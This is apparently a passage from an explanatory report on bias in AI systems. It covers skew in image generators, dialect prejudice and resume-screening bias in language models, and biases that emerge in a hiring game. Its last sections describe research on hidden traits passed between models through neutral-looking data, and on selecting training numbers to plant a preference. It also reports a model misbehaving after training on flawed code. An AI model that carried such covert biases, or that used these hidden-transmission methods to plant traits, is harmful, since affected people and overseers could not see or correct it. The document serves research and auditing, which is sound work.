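| Captions most similar to the prompts, short prompts | 6.8 points |
| Similar captions that don't mention sex, short prompts | 4.4 points |
| The training captions themselves used as prompts | 0.7 points |

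The last comparison is the most favorable to the model, because many captions state the person's sex and the generator nearly always followed them. For captions that don't, amplification was still only 2.1 points. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that the model mostly reproduces the bias in its data. But people who type "engineer" still get 10% women, and few will write prompts that resemble training captions. Wording can also reverse the skew. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

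### Settings that change the skew

A generator's output also depends on settings that have nothing to do with its training. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. At each step, a method called guidance compares the direction the model would take with the prompt to the direction it would take without one, then exaggerates the difference:

guided direction = s(prompt) + w × (s(prompt) − s(no prompt))

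A higher w makes the picture fit the prompt better. As a rough illustration, suppose a model has learned that 70% of lawyers and 50% of people in general are men. If guidance followed the formula exactly, setting w to 1 would square the odds of 7 to 3, and 84% of the lawyers pictured would be men. With w at 3, the share would be 97%.

In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) changed such settings while keeping each trained model fixed. They used data with a known bias, including digits that mostly had a particular color and faces in which young people were mostly women and old people mostly men. Stronger guidance increased the skew, which was smaller than in the training data when guidance was weak and steps were few, and larger when guidance was strong.

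The skew also grew with the number of steps in Stable Diffusion. With the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the stereotyped share rose from 94.9% to 98.7%. If the stereotype is a male lawyer, the share of pictures showing women fell from about one in 20 to one in 77. Picture quality stopped improving long before the skew stopped growing, so a developer could use fewer steps with little loss of quality. Roos and colleagues did not estimate the share of women among lawyers in LAION, so this result doesn't show whether the model amplifies the skew in its training data.

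The newest systems are harder to study because their makers keep the training data secret. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) examined 1,600 pictures from each of two commercial generators, made in January 2026 from prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". Software classified 93.7% of the people from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image as women and 70.6% of those from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as men. It classified 96% of the people from both as white. With OpenAI's model, the prompt "a human being" produced 99% men, while "someone" produced 73% women.

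Real differences between the people these two phrases describe could not plausibly make a collection of photographs 99% male for one and mostly female for the other, so the wording of captions, the training method or later adjustments must play a large part. Without the training data, nobody outside the companies can say how much each contributes, or whether the models amplify any skew in the data.

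### Is bias only a data problem?

In June 2020, researchers argued publicly about the role of data in bias after the release of PULSE, a Duke University program that turns a blurry face into a sharp one. Given a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, it produced a white man's face. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and that the same system would make everyone look African if developers trained it on pictures from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, replied that "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias" (quoted in The Gradient).

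LeCun replied in a 17-post thread that he had been explaining this particular case. He listed five causes of bias: the data, the features, the model's design, the objective it is trained on, and how people use it. He still regarded data as the main cause, because modern networks learn their own features. He ended by asking for an unemotional discussion. Many researchers found this condescending towards an expert on the subject, and Gebru withdrew from the discussion. According to VentureBeat, a Facebook vice president later apologized for the escalation. In a tutorial that month, Gebru went beyond technical causes and said that fairness was "about society as well".

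LeCun had good reason to blame the data for PULSE, since its training faces were mostly white, but the search method contributed too. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the artist Mario Klingemann got more varied faces from the same blurry picture and the same underlying generator by starting the search from different random points.

Another researcher, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, objected that the choice of loss matters, and suggested that a loss based on the average would make more faces white than one based on the median. The choice of loss does matter, but in simple cases the median-based loss produces more skew. For the 100 identical applicants, a model trained to minimize absolute error would predict the median, 1, instead of the average, 0.77, so its prediction would not reflect the minority at all.

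As a remedy, LeCun proposed showing the network equal numbers of examples from each category. Critics pointed out that this is also a choice about the training procedure. In the face-matching experiments, equal numbers often did not produce equal accuracy.

Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, argued against the "surprisingly sticky belief" that a model merely reflects its data. According to *Bias in the Machine?*, a later ethics paper that summarizes her case, fixing the data requires developers to know in advance which characteristics will matter and to have reliable labels for them. Developers rarely have both the knowledge and the labels. Changing the model can be less work. Hooker says accuracy for rare groups depends partly on how long a model is trained and whether it uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can influence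 the model. Such a limit can hurt groups with few records the most.

The experiments mostly support Gebru and Hooker. Hall and colleagues found amplification only when the data were biased, so the data were part of the cause in their experiments. But with the same data, they could increase or reduce the bias in the predictions by changing a network's size or how long they trained it, and Roos and colleagues changed the bias without retraining. A developer who can't get better data therefore still has ways to reduce the skew.

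### Choosing a rate in advance

None of this yet lets developers control how skewed a model's output will be. Biderman and colleagues imagine a developer who wants an image generator to show women in each profession as often as they appear there in US labor statistics, and ask what share of the training pictures should show women. Matching that share to the labor statistics is not enough, and they report that no current training method produces the desired rate.

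Companies have therefore changed the output in other ways. When OpenAI's DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. That made the pictures more varied, but the model still associated the word "CEO" with white men.

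## Dialect prejudice and hidden stereotypes in language models

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers first collect text, mostly from the web, and filter it. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next word in the filtered text. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant, largely by using people's ratings of its answers. Each stage can add or remove bias. Post-training has made models' open statements about race far more favorable, but experiments have found that racial stereotypes still affect their judgments when a prompt doesn't mention race.

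### What a filter removes

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a collection of 365 million English web documents that developers have used to train several language models. About half the pages were hosted in the United States. India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States.

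C4's makers started from an April 2019 snapshot of the web. To remove offensive language, they discarded every document containing any word on a blocklist originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Only 31% of the excluded documents that Dodge and colleagues sampled fell into mainly sexual categories. Others were about medicine, law or politics. Documents that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. The researchers read a sample of these removed documents and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless.

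The team also used a program that guesses a document's dialect. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in the English typical of white Americans.

After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of C4's documents. The same figures imply a share of only about 0.11% without the blocklist, so the filter worsened a shortage that mostly existed already. These estimates are rough because the program used to identify the dialect was trained on tweets, which differ from web pages. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports a range of 0.007% to 0.18% for major datasets.

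This is representation bias, which may explain why a model understands the dialect poorly, but not why it would associate the dialect with laziness or crime. That association requires text that makes the connection, and the web has plenty, including parodies of Black speech. A filter that removes much of what speakers write themselves may leave such parodies as a larger share of the remaining examples.

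Dodge and colleagues found one sign that models pick up attitudes from their training text. They gave a model trained on C4 a set of 294,000 questions about pairs of people from different ethnic groups, such as which of two women was a bad driver. Its answers were among the most favorable for "Jewish" and the least favorable for "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller, at 4.5 percentage points, in C4's New York Times articles, and there was no gap in its Al Jazeera articles.

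The researchers acknowledge that this is only a correlation. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) gives stronger evidence of causation because it changed the training text. Researchers trained language models further on partisan American tweets, and the models acquired the biases in those tweets.

### What prediction and ratings do to a stereotype

In pretraining, the loss for each word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. As with the 100 identical applicants, the average loss is lowest when the model's predictions match the shares in the data. If 70% of novelists who quote a character in some dialect then call the character lazy, the loss is lowest when the model gives "lazy" a probability of 70% in such passages. Recognizing the dialect also lowers the loss where no stereotype is involved, because a writer who uses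 its grammar in one sentence will probably use it in the next.

In post-training, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. A common version gives each answer a score r and assumes that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores. If raters mark down answers that call Black people lazy, such answers become rare.

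Some biases appear only when someone compares a model's answers to two prompts. A rater might see a model guess that the author of a tweet in African American English is a cook. Nothing in that answer looks offensive, and the rater can't know that the model would have guessed "professor" if the same message had been in standard English.

The reward model can also add its own bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* describes an earlier finding that reward models often gave lower scores to texts in African American English and were on average 4% less accurate on them.

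### The same message in two dialects

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, made the comparison that a rater can't. They adapted a method from linguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' characters. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation has "am" in place of "be". They put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be", and recorded how likely the model was to continue with various adjectives. The score for an adjective x was

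average of log( p(x | tweet in the dialect) / p(x | its translation) )

A positive score means the adjective is more likely after text in the dialect. The prompts never mentioned race, and the two versions had the same meaning, so any consistent difference had to come from the dialect. A second test with unrelated tweets in the two dialects gave similar results.

The team tested 12 versions of five models, and also asked them directly about African Americans. The table lists the five strongest associations for three OpenAI models. Of the three models, only GPT-3 had no training on human feedback.

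| Model | Asked about African Americans | Judging the writer from the dialect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

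To test whether any nonstandard English would have the same effect, the researchers tried texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with errors added. Neither a general bias against dialects nor one against unusual spelling and grammar could adequately explain the results. Eight features of African American English, such as "finna" for something about to happen, each evoked the stereotypes on their own, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly.

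Hofmann and colleagues compared the adjectives the models associated with speakers of the dialect with those Americans had chosen to describe African Americans in studies since 1933. The models' adjectives were closest to those from 1933, and even more negative. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the people in those studies described African Americans as a group and never judged anyone's dialect. In other experiments, people, like the models, have attached racial stereotypes to speakers of the dialect without knowing their race.

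The researchers then measured how strongly the models associated jobs with the dialect. The average score across 84 occupations was −0.046, which, if the logarithms are natural, means the models gave a typical job about 4.5% less probability when the text was in the dialect. The differences between jobs were larger. "Cook", "soldier" and "guard" were among the jobs most associated with the dialect, and "psychologist", "professor" and "economist" among the least. The scores accounted for about 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige.

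Hofmann and colleagues presented the models with an imaginary criminal trial in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models chose "convicted" over "acquitted" in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English, and in 62.1% when it was in standard English. For a defendant who had committed first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence over life in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. No court would decide a case from one unrelated tweet, and dialect might matter less in a file full of evidence, or more if the file contained hours of transcribed speech.

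### What human feedback changed

To measure the effect of human feedback, the researchers compared adjectives from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rating rose from −0.22 to 1.05 for African Americans and from −1.15 to −1.03 for writers of the dialect, though the second change could easily be due to chance.

Hofmann and colleagues write that such training can "exacerbate the discrepancy" between the two kinds of judgment. The gap more than doubled, but only because the open statements improved. The judgments from dialect did not get measurably better or worse. This compares only one pair of models, and OpenAI may have made other changes between them.

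Larger models predicted text in the dialect better and showed less prejudice when asked openly about African Americans, but they showed more when the dialect was the only cue. The researchers think this is because developers recognize open racism and have built filters and ratings to remove it, but had no measures against the subtler kind and seldom tested for it.

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, ask companies to give outside researchers saved copies of a model from each stage of training. Researchers could then test directly how much bias comes from pretraining and how much survives each later step. Marin-Llobet and colleagues already conclude that alignment training leaves covert bias intact and that this bias grows with model size. The dialect evidence supports the first claim better than the second, because the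 comparison of sizes relied on older models. Lehr owns shares in a company that works on removing bias from machine learning models.

### Whether the result holds in newer models

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, repeated the test on Meta's Llama 3.1, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4, all of which had gone through post-training. The models rated each tweet in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, rudeness and laziness.

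The models still gave the dialect worse ratings. The difference was much larger when a prompt showed both versions of a tweet side by side, similar to how an employer might compare applicants. A test that shows a model one text at a time can therefore underestimate the bias in a ranking system.

The bias grew further when the prompt named the dialects, although Hofmann's team had found that models describe African Americans favorably when asked about them directly. Hofmann's team had asked about the group in general, while Kondapally's team asked the model to rate a particular tweet labeled with its dialect. Post-training may have taught the models what to say about the group without changing how they rate a text.

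The researchers also post-trained models to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This reduced Llama's bias on several traits, including intelligence and politeness, when it rated tweets separately, but the improvement did not carry over consistently to side-by-side ratings.

The original result therefore holds in these three newer models, but they all date from 2024, and the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently. Models also change the dialect without flagging the change, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, an audit published in July 2026.

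### Models that pass the explicit tests

Post-training has left other hidden associations in place. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024; journal version 2025), Bai and colleagues adapted the implicit association test for chatbots, much as Caliskan's team had done for word vectors. In their test, the model must assign each word in a list, such as "professional", "baby" and "kitchen", to one of two names, such as John and Sara.

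Most of the models the researchers tried passed standard tests of explicit bias, which ask more or less directly for a prejudiced opinion. But they still tended to pair the words according to stereotypes about sex, race and other social categories.

The implications for a model's decisions are less clear. The model has to assign "kitchen" to somebody, so a very slight lean is enough to produce a completely stereotyped answer. It might also give that answer because it recognizes a familiar stereotype, without using the stereotype in other tasks. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that psychologists have long debated what the human test measures.

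There is some evidence that the pairings matter. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that results from the test correlate strongly with measures of bias in word vectors and help predict the decisions models make.

Models can sometimes recognize bias in their own answers. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes asking ChatGPT that question after it had completed the word test, and ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its associations. The 2026 study found that letting models reason before they answer reduced implicit bias, though only selectively. Developers can't assume that either step will happen when software requests a quick ranking from a model.

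### Résumés that differ only in name

Researchers can test language models the way they test employers, by submitting identical résumés under different names. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan had three models rank résumés for a range of jobs. The models favored names common among white people in 85% of tests and women's names in only 11%, according to the University of Washington (2024), where both worked. Black men fared worst, and Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds* reports that the models never favored them. These percentages measure how often the models favored a group, but not by how much.

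Later experiments often found a preference for women. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* (2025) reports that five leading language models tended to score women higher than equally qualified men, but Black men lower. All 22 models tested by David Rozado favored candidates with women's names, according to Gainrep's *AI hiring favors women over equally qualified men, study finds*. In another experiment, models that had seemed neutral began to recommend Black and female applicants more often after researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and an instruction to accept only the top 10%.

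The experiments probably disagree partly because they used models in different ways. Wilson and Caliskan tested what their Brookings article calls language model retrieval, in which software turns a job description and each résumé into a list of numbers and ranks the résumés by similarity. Those numbers come mostly from patterns in text, as word vectors do. The later experiments asked chatbots for a score or a choice, so post-training had more influence on the answer. Raters and developers know to look for discrimination by name, and training against it could overcorrect. That would also fit the dialect results, since a dialect is less obvious than a name. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly by comparing the same model before and after post-training.

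Whether researchers find bias also depends on how they ask the question. Suppose a chatbot compares two identical résumés, one from a man and one from a woman, and gives the woman's a 52% chance of being better. If it is set to always return the most likely answer, it will choose the woman's every time, much as a cut-off widened the gap in the hiring example. If it instead scores each résumé separately from 1 to 10, both will probably get an 8, and the researchers will find no bias.

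A first name can suggest a person's age or social class as well as race, and models are trained on far more text about common names than rare ones. Two teams that use different names to represent the same group may therefore be testing different things.

An employer therefore can't rely on a published finding that language models favor men or favor women. It has to test the model with the prompt, job and ranking method its recruiters will use.

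Employers also cannot count on recruiters to correct the bias. The University of Washington (2025) describes an experiment in which people who chose job candidates without help showed little bias, but those who got biased AI recommendations tended to follow them. Even when the bias was severe, they followed the recommendations about 90% of the time. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test.

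### Preferences among invented groups

All these explanations assume that a model's preference began in its training. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Princeton and the University of Chicago tested models on invented groups, for which no such preference could exist. They adapted a game that psychologists had used with people. A model acts as a hiring consultant in a fictional city and fills 40 vacancies, one at a time. Each vacancy has four applicants, one each from the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. After every choice, the model learns whether the person suited the job.

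Unknown to the model, every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job. The jobs fall into four types, according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. For example, doctors rank high on both and janitors low on both. To measure how far a model confined each group to particular types, Wu and colleagues calculated

stratification = 2 − average over groups of ( −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ )

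where pⱼ is the share of a group's hires that went to job type j. A group hired equally for all four types scores 0, one split equally between two types scores 1, and one confined to a single type scores 2.

Fair random hiring averages 0.25, because about ten hires per group rarely divide evenly. People scored 0.84, the leading models averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83. Newer and larger models generally scored higher than their predecessors, even though newer models tend to do better on standard bias tests. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* reports that the newest models in the study included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

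An early failure by an Aima doctor could lead a model to stop hiring Aima doctors, after which it got no evidence that might offset that failure. This feedback loop resembles the one in the patrol example, but it forms within a single conversation, without retraining.

If the invented names still carried some association from the training text, the same group should have ended up in the same jobs each time the game was repeated. In most cases the pattern varied between runs about as much as it did among people, which suggests that it came from the random results within each game. Claude Sonnet 4 was an exception when it had to answer without first writing out its reasoning. Its assignments varied less between runs, so the names or the order of the applicants may have influenced it.

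Training data probably still contributed to the general pattern. The models had to learn from text which jobs resemble each other, and their tendency to generalize from a few cases also comes from training. But the data can't explain why the Aima became janitors in one game and doctors in another.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, found that groups of interacting language models could develop strong collective biases even when no model showed one individually. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave two models reports of what other people had done. The models followed the crowd even when the reports clearly revealed nothing about those people's preferences. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that models may imitate biases described in scientific papers, including papers that correctly call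 them biases.

The hiring game makes it easy for a model to form a bias because every group has the same success rate. Any way of choosing produces about 36 good hires out of 40, so a model told only to maximize good hires gains nothing by trying other groups. When Wu and colleagues cut the success rate to 10%, the models generally spread their choices more evenly.

In another version, the groups differed slightly. Each succeeded 90% of the time at one type of job, while the others succeeded 75%, 80% or 85% of the time. Afterwards, the two models tested named the best group only 26.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration, but the test was nearly impossible because reliably telling a 90% success rate from an 85% one takes several hundred hires from each group. Even the longer version of the game had only 80 hires in total.

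Changing what the models had to maximize helped more than asking them to be fair. In the most effective remedy, the mayor paid an additional bonus of 1/(1 + n) for each hire, where n was the number of people the model had already hired from the same group for that type of job. Most models then spread the groups more evenly than random hiring would, although Google's Gemini remained biased.

Giving more information about the applicants also reduced stratification in a similar game about resettling refugees in Canadian cities. Adding each person's age and education lowered the stratification score by an average of 0.70, while adding hair color and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. An employer can supply relevant facts without changing the goal. A diversity bonus is harder to justify if groups differ in their success at a job, for example because of unequal education, since it can then reduce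 the number of good hires.

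## Traits passed on through data that look neutral

Counting the faces in a photograph collection can show that few have dark skin, but some training data pass on a bias that no such inspection reveals. Developers often train one language model on another's output, called distillation, because it is faster and cheaper than training from scratch. Experiments since 2025 have shown that the second model can pick up a preference from the first even when the text has no visible connection to that preference.

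### Owls in lists of numbers

Researchers led by Alex Cloud and Minh Le of Anthropic named this effect subliminal learning. According to Science in Poland's *AI models can secretly pass preferences to other systems, researchers find*, it was discovered by accident during research on a chatbot that behaved like an internet troll after training on flawed code. When researchers asked the chatbot for random numbers, it kept producing 666 and 420. They removed the numbers with bad associations and trained a second model on the rest, and that model also began to misbehave.

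The main experiment uses two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. The researchers instruct the teacher to love owls, for example, and have it continue short lists of numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers in the requested format. Then they train the student on the remaining replies, without the instruction, and ask for its favorite animal. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that when the model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, students gave the teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favorite. Both groups trained on numbers, so that alone can't explain the difference.

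van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download, and added politicians. For the Chinese model Qwen2.5, control students mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of their answers, and students of a Trump-favoring teacher in about 78%. The effect was uneven, however. Qwen students became less likely than the controls to choose elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals, and the French model Ministral showed almost no effect for any trait.

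### Looking for the trait in the data

Anna Sztyber-Betley, one of Cloud's co-authors, told Science in Poland that the owl-loving model often produced the number 121, and that figure 121 in the book *Birds of America* shows a snowy owl. This may be a coincidence, since people can find a meaning for almost any number afterwards. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from a neutral teacher's, and its AUC was 0.53, close to guessing.

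In some models, the signal lies partly in how often each number appears. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that matched only its number frequencies. The random lists reproduced 40–92% of the effect in small Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. Someone who compared the teacher's lists with a neutral teacher's might notice the difference in frequencies, but would still have to work out that it reflected a preference for elephants.

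Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tested whether software could identify the animal from the data. They had GPT-5.4-mini study examples and propose instructions that the teacher might have received, then told it how well each proposal predicted the numbers. In 20 attempts across four animals, it never named the animal. Its best proposal for the cat data described a "strict numeric puzzle solver".

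Their own method succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts. It puts a block of adjustable numbers where the model's instruction would normally go, and trains only that block until the model predicts the data well. It then prompts the same model to write out its instruction in words. The data therefore contained the information, but recovering it required access to a suitable model's internals.

### Why imitation moves the whole model

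A language model uses the same parameters to continue a list of numbers and to name an animal, so a change to them that affects one answer usually affects the other slightly. Cloud's team proved a theorem about this, which *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) restates. If the teacher and student start with the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on anything the teacher produces moves the student towards the teacher.

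A simplified version shows why. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that turned the starting model into the teacher. For some input, let g be the slope of the model's output with respect to its parameters. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g · Δ. With squared error as the loss, the student's step is proportional to (g · Δ) g, and the part of that step in the teacher's direction is proportional to

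(g · Δ) × (g · Δ) = (g · Δ)²

A square is never negative, so the step can't point away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. It makes progress towards the teacher unless the teacher's change has no effect on that output.

Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0. It writes the number a − b, and its owl score is 2a + b. Owl training moves the teacher to a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, which gives it an owl score of 0.5 and makes it write 0.1. Training the student to write 0.1 as well raises a and lowers b by equal amounts, until a = 0.05 and b = −0.05. The student's owl score is then 0.05, a tenth of the teacher's, although it trained only on the number. If another model's owl score were a + 2b, the same training would lower the score to −0.05.

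The theorem covers a single training step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee the direction of a whole training run. Kitkana and Arora examined longer training in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). They used a small network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to read handwritten digits. The student had the same starting parameters as the teacher, but learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, students read real digits with an average accuracy of 55%, compared with 10% for guessing.

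The student's training steps were nearly at right angles to the steps that would have taught it digits, with an average cosine of 0.0075. The small part they shared still taught the student digits, because it pointed in the same direction over many steps and added up. When the researchers removed that part from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

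Most language experiments give the teacher an instruction without changing its parameters, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that such an instruction acts much like adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's internal calculations, and that the student learns to add a similar list. For four of the 16 animals they tested in Qwen, adding the list did not make the model favor the animal, and students did not pick up that preference either.

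### Teachers and students with different starting points

In Cloud's experiments, training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but had no effect on Qwen2.5. Brodsky reports in *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* that Cloud told IBM developers therefore need to worry about the effect in only a limited number of settings. But the theorem proves only that a shared starting point is enough for the effect to occur, not that it is necessary.

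Tang and colleagues tested this with thousands of Pythia students. They counted the students that became more likely than any control student to name the teacher's animal, and measured the median gain among those students.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
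| Order of the pretraining data, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A different start usually made the effect much weaker but did not always remove it. One student that shared neither still gained 61 points. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so they may overstate the risk in normal use.

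Companies often train students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, not just the words it chose. In that setting, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for students that shared the teacher's starting point. The preference was also less hidden, because the teacher gave animal words a higher probability even where none appeared in the text. Leaving those words out of the loss sharply reduced the transfer.

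### Training choices that strengthen the effect

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argued that the effect was a fragile by-product of one training method, LoRA, which freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The researchers found that the preference did not transfer when they trained all the parameters, or when the adapter was very small or very large.

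*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that this conclusion depended on using too little data and the same step size for every adapter. With 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats and a suitable step size for each student, a student with all its parameters trained named cats 3% of the time, while one with the smallest possible adapter named them 87% of the time. With 500,000 lists, students of every kind picked up the preference strongly.

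Developers often limit how far training can change a model to avoid side effects, but here the limits made the side effect worse. Feng and colleagues hypothesize that loving cats is a simple change that helps predict all the lists at once, whereas memorizing each list takes more capacity. An add-on with little capacity would then have to rely on the simple change. Most of their experiments, however, used simple preferences.

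Chatbots usually receive a standard opening instruction, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and Nief also found that test results can depend on it. In one comparison, 50% of a student model's answers named wolves when the test used the same instruction as its training, but only 13% did when the test used none. The original model's rate was 9%, so a tester who left out the instruction could have missed almost the whole effect.

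### Skills and rules about people

A model's favorite animal is a harmless trait that a short instruction can produce. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether more complicated behavior could also pass through data that looks neutral. They trained a teacher model to count letters in text, had it answer ordinary requests, and removed anything about letters or spelling. A student model trained on 11,000 of these answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 59.8%. In an earlier version of the experiment, the student reached 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same requests stayed at 26.6%.

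Another of their experiments comes closer to discrimination. The teacher learned to answer in French when a request contained a woman's name, and in English otherwise. The student trained on the teacher's probabilities for number lists, which contained no names or French. It then answered in French for 23.5% of the requests with women's names and none of those with men's, so the rule had partly passed through the numbers. The rule was artificial, and nobody in these experiments tested whether something like dialect prejudice passes as easily.

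A teacher can pass a trait to a student without writing the student's training data. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trains only on its own answers and picks up a trait from the scores a judge model gives them. Feng and colleagues also tested another method, which picks examples from an existing collection according to how well they fit a hidden instruction.

In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed a model's stated favorite animal without using a teacher model. They generated uniformly random numbers, estimated which ones would push the model towards naming a particular animal, and left some of the others out of the loss. The numbers that worked best differed even between models with the same training recipe but different random starts, which is further evidence against a shared code like the owl in *Birds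 of America*. The work is preliminary, but it suggests that choosing data can introduce a bias even when the source has none.

### Bias over several generations

Models also write much of the text on the web, and later models train on it. If each model exaggerates what it learned, a visible skew could grow from one generation to the next, in a feedback loop like the one in the patrol example.

Suppose 70% of the lawyers in some human-written text are men, and each new model trains only on the previous model's stories. If every model reproduces the shares in its data exactly, the expected share of men stays at 70%. But software often uses a setting called temperature to make a model's most likely words even more likely. A temperature of 0.8 raises the odds between two words to the power 1/0.8, or 1.25. The first model then makes 74% of its lawyers men, the third 84%, the fifth 93% and the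 tenth more than 99.9%. If half of every generation's training text is the original human writing, the share levels off at about 80%, so mixing in human text limits the growth here but doesn't remove the initial exaggeration.

This differs from model collapse, in which repeated training on model-written data moves the output further from the original data. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites evidence that such training reduces the variety of words, sentence structures and meanings. It also cites later work suggesting that collapse depends on how the data are generated and how much human data developers keep.

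Chance alone can reduce variety. If each model trains on 100 passages from the previous one, an opinion that appears in 1% of the output has a 37% chance of being absent from the next training set, and later models can't recover it. Chance can also eventually make all the lawyers the same sex, but in this example there is a 30% chance that they will all be women, whereas an exaggeration like the one from temperature pushes towards men every time.

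A model can also keep a wide vocabulary while describing every lawyer as a man, so measuring variety doesn't reveal whether social bias is growing. Most studies of repeated training have measured variety, so there is much less evidence about social bias and still less about political bias. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* examines social bias using model-written biographies. For comparison, it repeatedly trains another model on the original human-written data, because any change that also appears in that model can't be due to model-written text.

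### Checking where the data came from

Removing offensive passages and balancing the examples of lawyers would correct the visible skew, but would not remove a preference hidden in lists of numbers. Cloud's team concluded that safety tests may need to cover "the origins of models and training data", according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. Developers would have to record which model wrote, scored or selected the data, what instructions it had, and whether it shares a starting point with the model in training. A shared starting point matters most when a company trains a new version from an existing model, since a model pretrained from scratch has different starting parameters.

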